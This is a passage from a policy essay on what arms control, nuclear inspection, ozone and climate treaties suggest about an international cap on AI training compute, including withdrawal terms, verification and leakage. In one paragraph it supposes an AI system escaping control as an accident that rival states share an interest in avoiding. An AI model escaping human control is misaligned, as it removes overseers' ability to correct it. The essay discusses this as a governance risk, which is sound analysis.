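| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |
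| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States withdrew, rejoined and gave notice again |

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT in 50 years. Two-party treaties are more fragile, because one withdrawal ends them.

An international limit on AI would need rules for loosening it as well as a way for states to leave, since keeping it after the danger had passed would forgo benefits without reducing risk. Finke considers a cap on training compute that binds NATO members and China, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. In his order of priority, a condition should track whether the risks have fallen, leave states enough control over their own decisions, be easy to verify and have a precedent in earlier treaties.

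These criteria often conflict. Everyone can verify that a fixed term has expired, but its expiry is not evidence of safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A rule that loosens the cap after a period without AI incidents would rest on evidence from restricted systems, which may not apply to more powerful ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately. A council of experts could judge the risks more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

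Finke therefore proposes an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

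A four-month notice period is fairly short by past standards. Koremenos and Nau analysed the notice periods of 86 international agreements in 2010, and Finke places four months at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements required longer notice. A short period protects members against outsiders but gives them less protection against one another. A member could prepare to race while still observing the cap, then give notice and leave the others only four months to respond. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so four months could matter a great deal. A notice period also restrains only states that choose to give notice. Russia, for example, stopped cooperating under New START by suspending its participation, without formally leaving the treaty.

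### Applying the averages to AI

Different kinds of AI agreement resemble different past treaties. Common technical standards resemble trade rules, since countries that share them gain access to one another's markets. A pause is closer to arms control treaties, whose average effect is too small or uncertain to measure. In the 2022 review, treaties negotiated by more countries also had weaker results, though Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive. An agreement among two or three states at the frontier of AI would at least avoid that problem.

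Comparing members with non-members would be less reliable for an AI agreement because the technology changes quickly. Governments took four years to negotiate the tobacco convention and almost two more to bring it into force, and Hoffman and colleagues thought ten years of data after its adoption might still be too little to reveal its effects. An AI agreement could become obsolete before anyone had measured its effect this way. If only two states built frontier AI, researchers would also have no similar non-members to compare them with, and would have to rely on other evidence, such as developers' spending plans from before the talks.

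The depth of an AI limit could also change within months. A compute cap above every developer's current plans constrains no one at first but may seriously constrain them a year later as budgets grow, so good compliance in the first year would be weak evidence about compliance in the second. Meanwhile, as Finke points out, better algorithms and data would keep improving models trained under the cap. A fixed cap could thus become both harder to comply with and less effective, so members would often have to negotiate adjustments.

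## Nuclear and other arms control

Individual cases can explain why one negotiation succeeds and another fails, which averages over many treaties don't. Cases are especially useful where rivals negotiated over several kinds of weapon at once or tried again after a failure. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

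### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. Neither provided for inspections, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the parties did not need them. A battleship was enormous and took years to build, usually in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers would expose an illegal one long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but considered them unimportant.

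Talks on armies and air forces failed. Conscription gave a country trained reserves it could call up quickly, and factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War closely enough to satisfy even the French. But Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it had promised in the Locarno treaties of 1925 to defend France against a German attack. Inspections would have shown France how little that promise was worth. American officials worried similarly about what Japan might learn of their defences in the Philippines.

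The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade. Competition in other weapons continued, and the treaties did not prevent a wider arms race or the Second World War. Their benefit was mainly the money saved on battleships, minus whatever the signatories spent on unrestricted weapons instead.

### Missiles that satellites could and couldn't count

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic nuclear forces. Eight years later they signed SALT I, which imposed similar limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

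The superpowers limited the weapons that satellites could see. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, points out that the agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers and missile defences but not warheads. Both sides responded by fitting several warheads to each missile. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could increase its warheads to 3,000 without building another silo. SALT I therefore changed the form of the arms race more than its scale, though it may have spared both sides some spending on launchers and defences.

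Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Soviet leaders refused because they expected the Americans to use them to study Soviet weapons in general. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

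In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for intrusive inspections at only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the arrangement good enough. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

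Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and their countries destroyed all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty went much further than SALT I because both sides gave up weapons they had already deployed. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

### Political change as an opening

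Better inspection methods may be only part of the explanation for the INF Treaty, because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks. Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes arms control more likely, even when nobody knows where the upheaval will lead. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest gives a rival state reason to doubt its earlier judgement of the country.

The following numbers are illustrative. An agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections, but only 2 with them because it can respond early. The expense of inspections and the secrets they expose together subtract 3 from the payoff. The table gives the state's expected payoff, compared with 0 for no agreement.

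| Chance that the rival would cheat | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −3.8 |
| 50% | −5 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 5.8 |

A state that thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat does best without an agreement. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowers that estimate to 50%, an agreement with inspections becomes worthwhile, although the state still has little reason to trust its rival. Vaynman calls this path "risking". Another path, "hedging", begins with good relations. States that trust each other may show restraint without a written agreement. When upheaval makes them less sure of each other, they add a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

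Both superpowers had such doubts in the year before the INF Treaty. Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Vaynman also tests the argument with statistics and on cases such as India and Pakistan. But upheaval is much more common than arms control, so an opening often leads to no agreement.

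### What nuclear inspectors count

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than any later treaty. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

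The NPT of 1968 is a more modest bargain. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Statistical studies suggest, but do not prove, that the NPT prevented several weapons programmes.

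The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance mainly by accounting for nuclear material. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. If a store received 100 kg of plutonium and shipped out 60 kg, inspectors expect to find 40 kg.

Inspectors track fissile material because producing it is the hardest part of a bomb programme to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain that the plants that make it are usually large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is quicker, and a state could do it at many military bases and pass it off as work on conventional explosives. The IAEA's traditional goals therefore depend on how much material a bomb requires and how quickly a state could turn that material into a bomb.

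| Material | Amount treated as enough for one bomb | Time within which inspectors aim to notice a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Accounting becomes less reliable at very large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without an obvious gap in its accounts. Seals and cameras partly make up for this.

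The case of Iraq showed a bigger weakness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the material that Iraq had declared and found no significant discrepancy. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site the inspectors knew well, in buildings they did not visit. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons.

The IAEA then began to look for undeclared nuclear work. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections beyond declared sites, and inspectors started taking swabs to detect tiny traces of nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, states declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

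Detection improved faster than enforcement. In 1992, samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under far more intrusive inspections. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States remained unconvinced and invaded in 2003.

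Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have endangered Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have revealed how he protected himself. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. His fears were realistic, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that could have revealed his security arrangements.

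American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But by 2002 the intelligence case rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts expected Iraq to hide its work well, so the lack of direct evidence did little to change their minds.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam's regime. This is hard to establish, because the United States was also trying to remove Saddam. If it wanted him gone whether or not he disarmed, even perfect inspections would not have secured a deal. The case still shows that a government may refuse inspectors when it has no weapons to hide, so refusal alone is weak evidence of cheating.

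### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992.

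The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the convention did not end the American programme. It did not stop the Soviet programme either. It may have discouraged other countries, but it may also have given false reassurance about the Soviet Union.

Inspections would have been difficult, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets.

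### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the series of treaties between the two countries that began with SALT I.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

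The Trump administration wanted a new treaty that included China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to RFE/RL. China declined to negotiate and said that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. The United States was thus unwilling to accept limits without China, which had little reason to accept them while its arsenal was still much smaller.

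In July, a Russian diplomat said the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed it was ready to draw on its reserve capacity (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*).

When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they jointly reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They announced no limits and no negotiations on limits. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026)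 thought China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations it considers unfair.

If both countries stay near the old limits, the caps may have done little to restrain them in the treaty's last years. The loss of information may matter more. New START provided for inspections and exchanges of data, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each side must now rely on its own intelligence to estimate how many warheads the other's missiles carry. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned in February that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States began to expand its deployed forces.

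### The case against arms control

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when states need it most. The hostility that makes limits valuable also makes states unwilling to accept limits that matter. Once relations improve, states can agree easily, but the agreement achieves less because the danger has receded.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) also argues that treaties put democracies at a disadvantage. Dodge says the United States keeps its promises while authoritarian rivals break inconvenient ones, as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles and Japan with the Washington naval limits. Leaders whose reputations depend on a treaty are slow to expose violations, so violators rarely face serious consequences. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without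 arms control as it has usually practised it.

Some of the history supports Gray. Woolf notes that treaties did not bring large cuts in deployed weapons until the 1980s, as relations between the superpowers improved. But hostile states have also made useful agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The test ban did little to slow the growth of their arsenals, but it reduced radioactive fallout on countries that had no part in the arms race.

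Coe and Vaynman answer the sceptics by arguing that even hostile states don't need to trust each other if monitoring is good enough. The naval limits held for over a decade among powers that distrusted one another, and a treaty that eventually collapses may still be worth having while it lasts.

This answer assumes that governments will respond when they catch a violation, and Dodge gives reason to doubt that they will. Dodge proposes that Congress demand an analysis of likely violations and a list of concrete consequences for them. Dodge also proposes a separate "red team" to challenge American negotiators' assumptions about the other side. An AI agreement could use both safeguards, particularly if a successful violation might give the violator a large lead within months.

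### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz finds that most of the literature acknowledges large differences between nuclear weapons and AI. How much these differences matter depends on what an agreement tries to control.

Advanced chips are AI's closest counterpart to plutonium and enriched uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few suppliers can make. But they give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from measuring nuclear material. They know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas 10,000 chips might run a translation service or train a dangerous model.

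Anyone with access to a trained model can easily copy the file and keep the original, whereas a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it. American and Soviet inspectors could confirm that the other side had destroyed its missiles, but deleting a model file proves little if a copy may exist elsewhere. Limits on dangerous models would therefore work best before training is complete. Secrecy offers limited protection. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project and expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate.

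Governments controlled early nuclear research, while companies build most frontier AI. Private ownership need not prevent inspections, since the IAEA inspects privately owned power reactors. The government signs the agreement and uses domestic law to make its companies comply. However, an AI developer may have more valuable trade secrets than a power company, and it can move its work abroad more easily than a power company can move a reactor.

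The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes so slowly that inspectors can use the same thresholds for decades. A limit on training compute would become outdated much faster. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a dangerous model every year, a cap set at a quarter of the current requirement provides no margin after two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts revise the cap regularly, for example when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. The INF Treaty took seven years from the first talks to signature, so an AI agreement would have to let a standing body revise the cap without a new treaty.

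Nuclear deterrence works because states expect retaliation if they attack, but that threat would not prevent an accident in which an AI system escapes control. Rivals therefore share an interest in avoiding such an accident, as they do in preventing accidental nuclear war. But governments have no evidence about loss of control comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima, which showed what nuclear weapons could do.

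Some works in Hatz's review try to adapt deterrence anyway. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states discourage a bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it depends on. Such threats might deter a deliberate race, but they would also encourage states to hide and defend their data centres, which would make inspections harder.

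Helping a rival avoid accidents can also expose secrets. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex safety technologies required more technical contact and trust. Governments might therefore find it easier to share general lessons from AI accidents than the detailed methods they use to control their best systems.

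### What AI negotiators can use

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because negotiators can learn what to avoid. Many of the works in the review advise against simply copying the IAEA. Mauricio Baker, whose work is also reviewed, is more hopeful about verification and argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

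The INF sensor is a good model for those methods because it revealed one fact and almost nothing else. An equivalent for AI might confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. Such tools take years to develop, and a political opportunity may end at the next election, so preparation matters. Inspectors would also need a way to search for undeclared data centres, since they could count declared chips carefully and still miss a secret project, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

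A country won't accept terms that keep it permanently behind just because the inspections are good. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for that reason, and China's objection to nuclear talks in 2026 was similar. Non-nuclear states accepted unequal terms in the NPT, but they received something in return. An agreement that preserved an American lead in AI would probably have to offer China something comparable.

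## Ozone and climate agreements

Environmental treaties have used penalties for states that stay out and payments for states that take part more often than arms control treaties have. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both and almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which deal with greenhouse gases, have achieved much less.

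### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the layer. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD, and in 1985 British scientists presented evidence of a "hole" in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

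A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Governments could therefore regulate these companies instead of millions of refrigerator owners.

The United States also had an unusually strong interest in acting. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly avoided deaths from cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have been worthwhile. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone, but the additional $2.2 trillion in benefits gave it a reason to bring other countries in.

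In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2011) argues that this comparison of costs and benefits explains why the United States easily adopted the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Daniel Magraw replies in the same article that Sunstein plays down other differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Governments may also act for reasons that such analysis leaves out.

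Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty penalized those that did not join. Members could not trade in the restricted chemicals with non-members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that this removed the competitive advantage of staying out.

A trade ban can reverse the incentives in Barrett's participation model. In the example with ten states, each state gains 2.5 by staying out, however many others have joined. Suppose a ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4 for each member that refuses to trade with it, without affecting members' payoffs. With six members, the penalty is 2.4, so outsiders stay out. With seven, it is 2.8, so they join one after another until all ten are members. The Montreal Protocol had a similar threshold, since it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption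 of the chemicals it controlled.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to create the fund. The fund is still fairly cheap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

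The Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest, but members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. They have done so six times and have also amended the treaty five times, mostly to add chemicals. A cap on training compute would need a similar procedure for tightening it.

### Falling emissions and an illegal revival

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. These substances have fallen by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by 2040 over most of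 the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty works. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusual weather, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. But it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their 2000 peak.

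The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries should have stopped producing it by 2010, but in 2018 NOAA scientists reported that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling too slowly. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. A second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions returned to the level scientists expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. China's compliance has since improved for CFC-12 too. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting fall using atmospheric observations.

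Discovering the CFC-11 emissions from China did not require factory inspections, because the gas drifts across borders. But detection took about six years, and there were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest of the increase in emissions. These gaps in monitoring remain, and at the November 2026 meeting members could not agree on arrangements for new stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose observed emissions don't match what countries report.

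Exemptions have also caused trouble. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that emissions have turned out quite differently. Governments could make the same mistake in an AI agreement by exempting an activity, such as running models after training, that seems harmless during negotiations.

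### Whether industry would have switched anyway

Sceptics doubt that the treaty deserves most of the credit. Consumers had boycotted spray cans and several governments had restricted them before 1987. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the early cuts voluntarily. DuPont, which could expect to profit from selling substitutes, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

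But substitutes for CFCs were not readily available. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as regulation became likely again. Most substitutes cost more, so a company that adopted them voluntarily risked losing customers to competitors that kept using CFCs. World production of CFCs had meanwhile recovered from the decline in their use in spray cans because other uses were growing. The factories that returned to CFC-11 after 2012 show that some buyers still preferred it when they could get it.

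Methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, was phased out more slowly than CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. For some crops, farmers had no replacement that was as good and as cheap, so governments granted them exemptions. Rich countries were supposed to finish the phase-out in 2005, yet American consumption in 2004 was more than double that of 2002. The exemptions dwindled only over the following decade. The same trade ban and fund applied to CFCs, so the lack of good substitutes probably explains much of the difference in speed.

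The treaty therefore seems to have sped up the switch and extended it to countries that would otherwise have waited. Estimates of its effect depend on the baseline. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, cites an estimate that the decline in these substances, which also trap heat, will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century. That estimate compares the decline with an extreme scenario of uncontrolled growth, but the boycotts and national bans would have prevented some of that growth even without a treaty.

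### Kyoto and emissions that moved abroad

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, which together promised to emit about 5% less greenhouse gas in 2008–2012 than in 1990. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so neither it nor China, the two largest emitters, had a binding limit.

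The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that complying with the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Estimates of climate damage have changed a lot since then, but at the time such figures gave American leaders little reason to join.

Kyoto also had a weak penalty. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a new target. Canada gave notice of its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target and its government estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion.

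Some targets required no effort. Russia was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed. It complied fully, but the target did not reduce its emissions, and it could sell its unused allowances to other countries.

Studies disagree about whether Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions in the countries that had them. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated a reduction of about 7%. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared major emitters with weighted combinations of countries that had no targets, and found very little evidence of any reduction.

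Even the more favourable study found no change in members' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import. When members' cuts cause emissions to rise elsewhere, economists call it leakage. If members cut their emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 30 million tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 30%. In later work, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that the targets raised the carbon emitted in making members' imports from countries without targets by about 8%. This effect is difficult to isolate because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its exports would have boomed anyway.

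Leakage could be worse for AI than for climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but an AI project may become more dangerous when it moves. Suppose a cap stops ten equally risky projects and three of them restart in countries outside the agreement. If weaker safeguards there make each one four times as dangerous, the total danger rises from 10 units to 12.

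### Self-chosen targets under the Paris Agreement

Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up on binding targets to include every country. Each chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. Experts review the reports, but countries face no penalty for making a weak pledge or missing one.

Participation is high. According to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate talks, 167 parties had communicated new pledges, 140 had submitted their first progress reports under the current rules, and experts had completed 112 reviews.

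The pledges are still far too weak to meet the agreement's goals. In its latest Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that global emissions would have to fall 45% by 2035 for warming to peak at about 1.7–1.8 °C and return to 1.5 °C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by only 11–15%, a quarter to a third of what is needed. UNEP expects 2.6 °C of warming if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

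Supporters of the Paris Agreement point out that projected warming used to be higher. The draft from the climate talks credits the agreement with lowering it from more than 4 °C, in some earlier projections, to about 2.6 °C. Carbon Brief notes that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and some early projections may have been too pessimistic. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), mentions evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but this does not establish how many of those policies governments adopted because of the agreement.

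Because the agreement has no penalties, it depends heavily on domestic politics. The second American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The United States will also leave the underlying climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). An earlier UNEP report, described in Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, estimated that the American exit and policy reversals would add about 0.1 °C of warming.

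American officials stayed away from the November 2026 talks in Antalya, but *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that visiting lawmakers and governors promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement. A country that joins and leaves with each change of government is an unreliable partner, even if every withdrawal is legal.

Those talks also showed a drawback of bargaining among nearly 200 governments that decide by consensus. The talks were the longest in the history of the annual climate conferences and failed to produce their main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) explains that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

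### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

Nordhaus proposed a different solution in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. A country that sells $500 billion of goods a year to the club would pay up to $15 billion under a 3% tariff. It would be better off joining if cutting its emissions cost less than that.

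In Nordhaus's simulations, voluntary agreements without a penalty collapsed to almost nothing, while small tariffs on non-members held together a large club of countries that cut emissions substantially. This worked only at moderate carbon prices. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff attracted few members, because joining cost more than paying the tariff. Nordhaus also assumed that non-members wouldn't retaliate with tariffs of their own.

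No government has tried this design. The closest measure is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a charge on imports of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers owe the charge on goods imported since January 2026, though they do not have to buy the first certificates to pay it until 2027. They pay the EU carbon price on the emissions from making the product, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. If the EU price is €80 a tonne and the exporting country charges €30, the importer owes €50 a tonne. If the exporting country raises its own price to €80, its government can collect that €50 instead of the EU.

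The EU's carbon border charge appears to have influenced some governments. In 2025 Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. The timing and the choice of industries suggest a link, but both governments had been preparing carbon markets for years, so the charge may have affected the schedule more than the decision.

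The charge has also provoked resentment. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network, reports that many developing countries criticised the draft agreement for not addressing the effects of such trade measures. Poorer exporters see a rich market setting terms for them without offering much in return. The Montreal Protocol avoided some of this hostility by combining its trade ban with a fund.

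### How far the ozone model fits AI

Frontier AI has few producers, as the CFC industry did. This gives AI agreements a major advantage over climate agreements, which have to change how almost every business uses energy. Governments could restrict a handful of AI developers and chip suppliers without regulating everyone who uses a chatbot.

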